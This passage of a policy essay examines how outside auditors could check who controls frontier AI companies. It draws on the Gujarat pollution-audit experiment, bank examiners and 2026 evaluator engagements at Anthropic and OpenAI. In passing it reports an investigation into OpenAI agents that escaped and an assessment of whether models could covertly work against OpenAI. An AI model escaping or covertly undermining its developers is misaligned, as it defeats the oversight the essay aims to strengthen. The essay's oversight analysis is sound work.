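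The plants hired and paid the auditors, and they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for work that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often did not take all the readings, even though the rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and meant that a firm caught filing false reports could lose its licence.

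With the regulator's agreement, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the existing rules.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, whatever the two agreed | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
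| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, higher pay for readings close to the re-checks |

In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500. The average stayed at 45,000.

To check how honestly auditors reported under the usual system, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants still using it, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

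Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to file a false pass, a drop of 23 percentage points. They reported pollution readings 50% to 70% higher than auditors under the old rules. Some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and they reported more truthfully on plants that had not hired them. So the experiment had changed auditors' incentives to report honestly, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors.

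Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for plants far above the limit.

The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The researchers argue that each depends on the others. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the audits, and without random assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency would win business even with re-checks. A flat fee is of little use if it does not cover the cost of the work. The researchers also caution that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

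### What carries over to a handful of AI companies

Central payment is the easiest arrangement to carry over to AI companies. Suppose five frontier developers each pay $10 million a year into a common fund, and each audit costs $8 million. The fund pays for five audits and has $10 million left for re-checks, and no chief executive can cut an auditor's fee. These figures are invented, but sums of this size would be small for these companies.

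Random assignment is harder with so few AI auditors and developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If there are only five or six competent AI auditors, a company can get to know all of them, and an auditor that antagonizes one of five developers loses a fifth of its possible clients or future employers. Random assignment would still stop a company from shopping for the most lenient firm.

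How well a re-check works depends on what the auditor measured. A second team can repeat a pollution reading ten days later, and it can repeat some checks on control of an AI company too. It can draw a new sample from the logs of internal model use, check who approved each use, or recalculate voting power. It cannot repeat a judgement that the board is independent in the same way, and two honest interviewers may hear different things from the same employee. Paying auditors for accuracy would be risky for judgements and interviews, because there is no true reading to compare against and the scheme would reward auditors for agreeing with whoever checks them.

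The frequency has to change as well. With five audits a year, re-checking 20% means re-checking one, so each company would be re-checked once every five years on average. Repeating a fifth of the tests within every audit would be better.

Even then, exposure must cost the auditor enough to deter it. Suppose an auditor can keep a $10 million contract by softening a finding, and there is a 20% chance that a re-check exposes it. The auditor has a financial reason to be honest only if exposure costs it more than $50 million, since 20% of $50 million is $10 million. A fine like EY's would be far too small, but losing accreditation might cost the auditor that much.

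Side payments would also differ from the cash a textile plant could offer an auditor. A frontier developer can offer a job with shares or early use of a model that nobody else has, and paying auditors from a central fund does not prevent either offer.

### Who should appoint the auditor

Four arrangements are possible, and all of them have precedents outside AI.

| Who appoints | Precedent | Main danger in an audit of control |
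|---|---|---|
| Management | Environmental audits in Gujarat before the experiment | The person under examination picks the examiner |
| Independent directors | Audits of American listed companies since 2002 | A founder with most of the votes can replace the directors |
| A regulator | Bank examinations, which the state's own staff carry out | The government may want a friendly auditor, or a friendly company |
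| The manager of a common pool | The Gujarat experiment | Whoever admits auditors to the pool decides what kind of auditor a company can get |

Appointment by management is the easiest option to rule out if the audit is meant to check power inside the company. According to *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), auditors want to win the next contract, which gives them a reason to be lenient when the company selects them and to do good work when a public body does.

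Independent directors are an option where someone other than the chief executive controls their seats. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can already approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, comes close to this arrangement. But an audit of control would also have to examine the trust, and the trust should not choose its own auditor. The same applies to the OpenAI Foundation.

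Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes in high-risk industries, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software and company accounts, to see when the state takes over the work. Public bodies did more of it themselves where the possible harm to outsiders was large and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and the company's claims were expensive to verify. They also did more in concentrated markets, because a government can inspect a few firms itself but not thousands. The state was heavily involved in auditing aviation and nuclear cybersecurity but had little role in auditing radio devices.

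From this, the study derives a procedure for choosing an auditor, which is to ask how critical the audit is, then who has or can build the staff, skill and access to do it, and then to pick the type of auditor that fits. For AI, the study recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive tests of models. Private firms would audit governance and security under public oversight, and an authority could appoint them from a pool according to expertise. The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure whether the audits work.

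An audit of concentrated control is a governance audit, so their scheme would assign it to private firms. But the governance audits they have in mind mostly check documents about risk and quality management. An audit of whether a chief executive can bypass the board, or use the strongest models alone, scores high on most of their tests for criticality, because the harm could reach people far outside the company, the records are sensitive, and the person with the most to hide controls them. By that reasoning, the company should not choose this auditor, even if a private firm does the work.

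Brundage and colleagues would leave audits to private firms and non-profits, partly because they do not want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. The government would back a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

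In a 2022 paper called *Outsider Oversight*, the AI researcher Deborah Raji and three co-authors similarly proposed an oversight board to accredit AI auditors and a national system for reporting incidents. After reviewing audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, they warned that audits were unlikely to make anyone accountable without such institutions.

No such board exists for AI. A legislature that created one would be wise to fund it by a compulsory levy, as the PCAOB is funded, and to expect that some later majority will try to close it.

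Under a common pool, an oversight board might accredit the auditors, collect a levy from every frontier developer and assign each developer, including Larkfield, an auditor for a single three-year term. Neither Larkfield nor the auditor could end the term early without showing the board a good reason. Because the term would not be renewable, the auditor could not win another one by pleasing the founder in its last year. Its staff might still hope for a job at Larkfield, so a cooling-off period would be needed before they could take one.

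### What the evaluators ask for

Today's embedded evaluators work without any of this, on terms that each company agrees with them. On 18 September 2026 more than 100 people, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent. No frontier developer owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
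- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect certain interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
- Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
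- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees.

The conditions were written for evaluations of AI risk, but they would also suit an auditor of control. Many of the signatories, including one member of METR's staff, work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have a stake in the terms. That does not make the terms unreasonable, but it does mean that the letter is stricter about what companies must provide than about what evaluators must give up.

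On the same day, Anthropic announced an arrangement that seems to fail the condition on other business. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators inside the company. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. As with Andersen, the firm doing the checking has another commercial relationship to protect, and Accenture's size is not much comfort, since Andersen was enormous too.

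Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) openly acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc reports that the company would prefer pooled or government money but is paying directly because neither exists. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among an evaluator's requirements and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

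Evaluators disagree about taking money from AI companies. METR accepts none. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as in larger and older industries. Both positions have merit. Free audits leave the auditor dependent on donors, and the lesson of Gujarat is that a fee does little harm if the client can neither set it nor withhold it.

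### The dispute over METR

Most of the argument has been about METR because it is the evaluator most deeply involved at Anthropic. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with an unqualified no.

The essay puts most weight on personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. The review would be inexpensive, and METR would find it awkward to refuse because it advises others on transparency.

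METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It lists many foundations and individual donors as funders, along with Britain's AI Security Institute. Gyges replies that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a programme at RAND, a research institute, which got the money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits that this cannot be proved. The evidence is thin, but it points to a gap in METR's stated rule on donations, which covers companies' employees but not their investors.

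METR accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for use of their models, and calls the amount significant. Gyges puts their value in the millions of dollars. An evaluator has to use the model it is evaluating, but METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, and a company could take that benefit away. A common fund could buy the tokens instead.

Two of the objections would apply to any small organisation in METR's place. METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges treats that power as the least of the problems, but for an audit of control it is probably the greatest. Even a team with no friends at Anthropic could stay only as long as the chief executive allowed it.

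METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May 2026, while it depended on Anthropic for access, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and question framing. An evaluator that only wanted to be invited back would have written something milder. However, the dispute was about how to reason from evidence, and nobody's job was at stake. METR has also said that its early work with AI companies consisted of informal pilots and should not be called an audit, so much of the anger in the essay is about a role that others have given METR.

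Evaluators' own rules leave room for more such disputes. The Forum's letter recommends a standard called AEF-1, under which evaluators state whether anyone on an evaluation also works for the company. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic before its share sale was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the form was still "No". The public knows about the talks because METR disclosed them, but disclosure does not remove the temptation to favor a prospective employer. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about interests over the previous 48 months.

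AEF-1 also bars the audited company from controlling an evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, a research company that OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026 and in which Anthropic had invested the year before. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But the question of competitors' involvement will keep coming up, because Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A rival would have a strong incentive to search thoroughly for problems, but might also exaggerate them.

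### When the auditor stays too long

Gyges contrasts METR with bank supervisors, who work for the government and whom a bank cannot throw out. The contrast in powers is correct, but supervisors can also grow too close to the companies they supervise.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the American central bank, keeps examiners inside the largest banks. In 2011 it hired a lawyer, Carmen Segarra, to examine the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change the finding. They dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months in the job.

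Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made the recordings public in 2014. In one recording, the examiners discuss a deal between Goldman and a Spanish bank that a senior supervisor thought legal but shady. They planned to confront Goldman about it but then questioned the bank's staff rather gently. Afterwards, one of them worried that a harder line might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals in future.

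The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without a trial of the facts, so her account of her firing remains contested. The recordings are harder to dispute, and they are consistent with a review that the New York Fed itself commissioned in 2009 from David Beim, a finance professor. Beim described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up to their own managers.

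Staff moves from the New York Fed to Goldman also caused trouble. In 2014 an examiner who had made that move obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague. Goldman later paid $50 million to New York State's banking regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve over the leak.

The examiner who worried about discouraging Goldman had a legal right to the information. An embedded evaluator who is in the building by invitation has much more reason to worry. Such evaluators also share offices and lunches with the people they assess, often for months, and may admire their work, so they can lose their independence without being bribed. Duflo and colleagues cite an argument from earlier psychological work that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial. Their own results suggest that better incentives can overcome at least some of this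 bias, although a Gujarat auditor spent only about three days a year at each plant.

One remedy is to rotate individual evaluators while keeping the same auditing organisation. Each evaluator would move off a company after two years, with departures staggered so that the team does not lose its knowledge all at once. Another is to have a second team, which has never worked on site, review the draft findings and keep every version. The company must have no say over who sits on that team, or it may get critical reviewers removed, as happened when Arthur Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

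Cooling-off periods also help. Brundage and colleagues want them both for people who leave a developer to become auditors and for auditors who leave to join a developer. The right length is hard to set. A four-year ban would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models today, while a ban of a few months would do very little. The ban could be longer for an audit of control, because most of that work needs people who can read minutes, trace approvals and conduct interviews, many of whom have never worked in AI.

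### An auditor as one faction's ally

An auditor can be independent of the company and still be loyal to a political movement, a government or a rival group of executives. Any of these might want its allies in the role, because whoever audits control of a frontier developer learns who has power there, may handle its strongest models and can embarrass its leaders. An audit meant to prevent one small group from gaining too much influence could then give that influence to another.

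*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have already singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI agents' escape is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR said he joined the board after the investigation ended.

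AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluate models. This is a good defence of any particular appointment but a weaker one of the whole system, because if nearly everyone qualified to audit a company shares its leaders' friends and assumptions, they may all miss the same things. However, a shared outlook does not prove bias, since people who fear powerful AI have a motive to be hard on the companies that build it.

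A fair selection procedure does not solve this by itself. Suppose a pool has six auditors, four of whom sympathise with the same movement. An auditor drawn by lot will be a sympathiser two times in three. If the movement's supporters and opponents each strike one name before the draw, as the parties to an arbitration often do, the supporters will strike one of the two outsiders and the opponents will strike one of the four sympathisers. That leaves three sympathisers and one outsider, which raises the chance of drawing a sympathiser to 75%, and only a broader pool would lower it.

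It is easier to find auditors with varied backgrounds for this kind of audit than for tests of models. Stein and colleagues note that governance audits draw on skills that already exist in other industries. Former bank examiners, fraud investigators and accountants could do most of an audit of control, with a few machine-learning specialists to help with logs and access systems. These auditors would have their own loyalties, but they probably wouldn't all share the same ones.

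Auditors should also disclose non-financial interests. Their declarations could cover close personal relationships with the company's staff, recent job discussions, and senior roles in organisations that campaign on AI. They should not have to declare their opinions, because a government that can exclude auditors for their views can in practice choose the auditor.

A faction would gain less by capturing the auditor if the auditor's mandate lets it examine and report but not appoint executives, vote on releases or use the strongest models for its own purposes. The company should log the auditor's use of its models as it logs everyone else's, and somebody outside the audit team should read those logs.

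## Giving the auditor access to systems, staff and records

An auditor will learn little if Larkfield's founder decides what the auditor sees, even if the founder neither chose nor pays the auditor. Charnock and colleagues, writing for the research institute GovAI, divide the evidence inside an AI company into three sources: its systems, its staff and its documents. The right-hand column of this table is a proposal for how an auditor of control could use each source.

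| Source | What a safety evaluator mainly needs | What an auditor of control would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Monitoring software, agents' permissions, unreleased models | Logs of who used which model, the history of permission changes, the accounts of computing power |
| Staff | Interviews and demonstrations with researchers and engineers | Private interviews with directors, administrators and former employees; internal messages; a seat at board meetings |
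| Documents | Test results, incident reports, agents' activity logs | Board minutes and papers, decision records, shareholder agreements, waivers |

### What each source can show

An auditor with direct access to a company's systems does not have to rely on summaries that staff have prepared. For example, if an administrator gives the founder unmonitored use of a model on Friday evening and withdraws it on Sunday, Monday's list of permissions will look normal. The history of changes will show both changes, provided the administrator cannot edit it. Records of computing power should likewise show the company's total as well as each project's share, because an unlisted project will appear only as a gap between the total and the sum of the shares.

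Read-only access would be enough for nearly all of this work, and the European Central Bank's inspectors get the same access at the banks they visit. Safety evaluators often need more because they test live monitoring systems by attacking them, which can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. An auditor checking for power concentration also wouldn't need the models' weights or the company's training methods, unless the audit includes a search for secret loyalties, which would probably need a separate team.

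Staff know things that nobody has written down. At Larkfield the most useful witnesses might be fairly junior, such as the administrator who grants permissions or the engineer who was on duty when an unusual request came in. Former employees have less to fear from the founder, although Larkfield would have to release them from any confidentiality agreements. The auditor should choose whom to interview and meet them without a manager or company lawyer in the room. Interviewing more people also helps protect those who complain. If the auditor speaks to three people and then reports a complaint, the founder can probably guess who made it, but guessing is much harder if the auditor has spoken to forty, some of them drawn at random.

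Internal messages can show whether the directors settled a question themselves or learned of the answer afterwards, but they are also the most intrusive item on the list. Charnock and colleagues warn that messaging channels mix relevant material with personal information and unrelated strategy. For each decision in Larkfield's table, an auditor could start by asking only for messages between the people named in that row from the two weeks before the decision. That would leave out most private conversation, but it would also miss any decision that nobody entered in the table, so the auditor needs a way to ask for more.

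Charnock and colleagues include board minutes in their list of documents. Minutes usually record what a board decided but little about how it decided, so the auditor would also want the papers that directors received and when they received them. A director who gets a 200-page proposal an hour before the vote has the formal right to refuse it but little practical ability to do so. Some important documents never reach the board. For example, a loan agreement or a contract with a supplier of computing power can give an outsider a veto that isn't in the bylaws.

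### Access equal to whose?

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving auditors the same access as employees who do similar work, meaning the company's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. This benchmark is sensible for safety work and easy to apply, because the company has already decided what access those employees need.

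Giving the auditor the same access as a senior researcher does not work for an audit of control, because a senior researcher at Larkfield cannot read the board's minutes or the founder's messages. The head of internal audit would be a better comparison, but in many companies that person reports to the chief executive and may have learned not to ask for certain files. It would be safer to define access by subject and let the auditor see any record that bears on a decision in the table, whoever holds it.

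No list drawn up in advance will cover everything, so Charnock and colleagues want companies to grant further requests by default and to refuse only for a specific reason that they share with the evaluator. In an audit of control, it also matters who decides. If the auditor asks for the log of the founder's model use, the founder should have no part in the decision. Larkfield could send disputed requests to its safety committee, with a deadline of perhaps five working days, and the auditor could keep a list of every refusal, who made it and the reason they gave.

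Some refusals will be reasonable, because a message thread may contain an employee's medical details or a board paper may describe an unannounced takeover. The auditor can often accept a substitute, such as reading the paper on a company screen without taking a copy. In financial auditing, if a listed company restricts what its auditor can examine in a section 404 audit and no substitute will do, the auditor has to withdraw or decline to give an opinion. Investors would notice either one, so companies rarely let a dispute get that far.

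### How long to stay and when to come

An assessment can last for a fixed period, run until the evaluators have answered their questions, or continue indefinitely. A fixed period is the easiest to plan and to get a company to accept. But evaluators have to choose the length before they understand what they are looking at, and a deadline discourages them from following up on surprises. An open-ended assessment avoids both problems but needs a stopping rule, since the evaluators and the company may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient.

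Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence, mainly because AI companies change their models, tools and monitoring so quickly that findings go out of date. They concede that the cost is harder to justify where systems change slowly. An audit of control covers both slow-changing and fast-changing systems. Larkfield's share structure may stay the same for years, so a yearly check would be enough. Permission to use the strongest model can change in a minute, so the auditor needs standing access to the logs but may not need to be based at the company.

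If audit visits are arranged ad hoc, the company can invite evaluators when it expects a good result. A regular schedule prevents this but gives the company time to fix or hide problems before each visit. The company and the auditor can also agree in advance on events that trigger a visit. For an audit of who controls the company, these might include a change to the charter, the departure of a senior safety official, or a decision to keep a finished model internal. Many such events are visible only from inside, so the auditor depends on the company to report them. A few are public anyway. For example, a company listed in the United States must announce a director's departure within four business days.

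The last option is to arrive unannounced, as inspectors do at nuclear sites, food businesses and drug factories. Suppose an auditor spends four weeks of the year at Larkfield. A founder who knows the dates can schedule a two-week improper arrangement around them. If the auditor picks the four weeks at random, the chance of being there during at least part of that arrangement is about 15%. For an arrangement that lasts half the year, it is about 94%. Surprise visits are therefore much more likely to catch long arrangements than short ones, for which the auditor has to rely on records that the company cannot delete.

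Charnock and colleagues point out that surprise visits are awkward to organise, because evaluators need vetting, supervision and equipment before they can see anything. An auditor who already has a pass and a company laptop avoids most of that, and might only need to ask, without notice, for everything about one decision.

### Bank examiners and invited guests

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, keeps examiners permanently on site at those with more than $500 billion in assets. Their daily work may closely resemble an embedded evaluator's, but the consequences differ when the host refuses a request.

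A federal statute gives national bank examiners the power to examine all of a bank's affairs and to question its officers and agents under oath. A bank cannot negotiate the scope of an examination or make the examiners leave. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. An embedded evaluator has none of these powers, which is one reason Gyges rejects Anthropic's comparison with banking.

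The auditors of listed companies have an intermediate status. They work under a contract, and the client's audit committee can replace them. But the company must have an auditor because it has to file audited accounts, and American law forbids its directors and officers to mislead that auditor. A legislature could take the same approach to control of frontier developers, without turning auditors into officials, by requiring a completed audit every year and making it an offence to deceive the auditor.

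Until then, a contract has to protect the auditor's access. Larkfield's contract could set a minimum term and allow only directors whom the founder does not control to end it early. It could also continue access during a 90-day notice period and give the auditor the right to announce that its access had ended. These clauses would make removing the auditor slower and more embarrassing, but the company could still break the contract and pay damages. Those damages might be small, because it is hard to put a value on what an auditor loses when it is refused meeting minutes.

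The contract also has to protect the auditor from lawsuits by the company. Charnock and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a promise not to sue evaluators for work they do in good faith within the agreed scope. They acknowledge that the limits of that scope are hard to define. This would be a serious problem in an audit of control, because the person under examination is also the one who might sue, and could claim that a particular message was outside the scope. An outside arbitrator could settle such claims. The contract should also say that nothing in it removes the auditors' legal rights as whistleblowers.

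Governments could make evaluators' access more secure, although the Goldman Sachs recordings suggest that people with statutory powers don't always use them. Anthropic aims to produce a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Engagements at Anthropic and OpenAI

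The engagements so far have grown quickly from a very small start, and all of them depend on agreements with the companies.

| Engagement | Size and length | Published scope |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal AI agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days on site | What OpenAI's agents did in one incident |
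| METR at Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October 2026 | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Six people, with no end date | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |

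The first visit was a one-off, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned. It took place during a wider exercise that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models, and any company could withdraw at any time.

The two groups had planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI, which agreed to two further visits to clarify questions about the data and fill gaps in it. The groups could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and 1.2 million message-board entries. This was far too much for a few people to read, so AI systems did much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of computing credits. An auditor of control who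 asked for a year of internal messages would face a similar problem, although searching for named people and dates should cost much less.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic between August and October and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic also gave them a private version of its own risk report. An auditor examining who controls a company would want much of this information. Figures on computing power and headcount can show how far the company still depends on its human researchers, and therefore how many people could still refuse an order. METR's purpose was to estimate the speed of research, and it used the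 data for that.

Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, the six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain kinds of information but cannot veto publication.

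OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give each access to what its evaluation needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

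Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. That seems right, since an employee's access is not usually limited to one training run. However, OpenAI describes this as a first phase, and it was under no legal obligation to let anyone in.

One of Apollo's terms would severely weaken an audit of control. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is tolerable for technical claims, because employees sometimes misremember and a second source usually exists. But if an engineer says that nobody dares to contradict the chief executive, there may be no document to confirm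 it, and then Apollo could publish the claim only if the company attested to its own leader's behaviour.

None of these published scopes covers who controls the company. An evaluator might come across signs of concentrated control but has no stated duty to look for them.

### Trade secrets, legal privilege and silence

Companies have good reason to hesitate, because an evaluator on site picks up trade secrets from meetings and corridor conversations as well as files, some of which would be very valuable to a competitor. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

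Other fields have ways to limit the risk of leaks. In American patent lawsuits, experts read a rival's source code on a locked-down computer at a lawyer's office, where staff log every inspection and nobody removes a copy. Companies planning a merger exchange their most sensitive figures in "clean rooms" with similar rules. An AI company can issue its own laptops, keep visitors away from unrelated work and check what leaves the building. An auditor of control needs fewer technical secrets than a safety evaluator, but more commercial and personal ones. A leak about a quarrel on the board could move a listed company's share price.

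Legal privilege is a less obvious difficulty. Communications between a company and its lawyers are normally protected from disclosure in court, but American courts have generally held that a company gives up that protection when it shows them to an outside auditor. Board papers often contain legal advice, so a cautious general counsel will want to withhold them. A company may also have to disclose documents it commissions after a crisis. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A shareholder's lawyer could similarly seek an auditor's notes on who overruled whom.

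Under federal law, a bank can give privileged material to a federal banking agency without waiving the privilege towards anyone else. A private auditor cannot offer the same protection by contract, because a contract does not bind courts or third parties. The auditor can instead ask the company to separate legal advice from the rest of a document and to list what it has withheld. This is clumsy. The company could also label an embarrassing decision as legal advice, so someone independent should check a sample of the labels.

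Access would do the most harm to an audit of control if it led staff to stop speaking openly. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators cannot see. If Larkfield's directors know that the auditor reads their messages, they may telephone instead. The written record would then look cleaner once the audit began, and the company might make worse decisions because people would stop putting their doubts in writing.

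American financial regulators have faced this problem too. In September 2022, they fined a group of Wall Street firms about $1.8 billion because staff had discussed business in private messages that the firms did not keep. The regulators did not have to show what was in the messages, because failing to keep them was itself the offence. Larkfield could apply the same principle by having a decision in the table take effect only when someone records it in the official system, with the names and the reasons. People could still talk by phone, but no administrator could act on the call. This would not help with a decision to do nothing, such as quietly dropping an objection, because nobody has to carry it out.

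### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who deal with outside safety organisations can put their jobs at risk. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), which relayed the report, described the recipient as "a third-party AI safety organization".

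Some readers assumed this meant METR. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of OpenAI's escaped agents, which Balesni had also worked on. Neither fact shows that METR was the recipient or that the dismissals resulted from the investigation.

An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that on 9 October the company called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said that its decision to fire them had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns.

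The researchers deny misconduct. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, that they had acted within the working norms of the time, that employees had been encouraged to draw on independent safety organisations, and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the company had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this.

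The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published what the three shared, and a company must be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets. The researchers have an interest in describing their conduct as normal, and OpenAI has an interest in describing it as a breach. Whoever is right, colleagues who cannot tell which conversations with outsiders are allowed will probably avoid all of them, including conversations with an auditor.

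American law gives such an engineer little protection. A bank may not dismiss an employee for telling a federal banking agency about a possible violation of law or gross mismanagement. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a catastrophic danger. It does not cover warnings to an outside auditor, and a chief executive's habit of bypassing the board may not count as a catastrophic danger.

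The audit contract and the company's employment contracts could fill part of the gap. Larkfield could state in writing that employees never breach confidentiality by giving a named auditor information within the audit's scope. This protection would have to cover employees who approach the auditor as well as those the auditor calls in. It would not cover disclosures to any other outside group, so the company would have the clear boundary that both sides at OpenAI say they want or thought they had.

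Such a promise needs someone other than the founder to enforce it. Larkfield could bar managers from asking who has spoken to the auditor, and require its safety committee to approve the dismissal of anyone the auditor has interviewed in the past year. The auditor would keep a confidential list of those people and tell the committee only whether a name was on it. If the auditor has interviewed many people at random, being on the list reveals little about what anyone said. The founder could still make a disloyal engineer's job unpleasant in ways the committee never reviews, and staff will know that when they decide how much to tell the auditor.

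## Testing who really controls decisions and models

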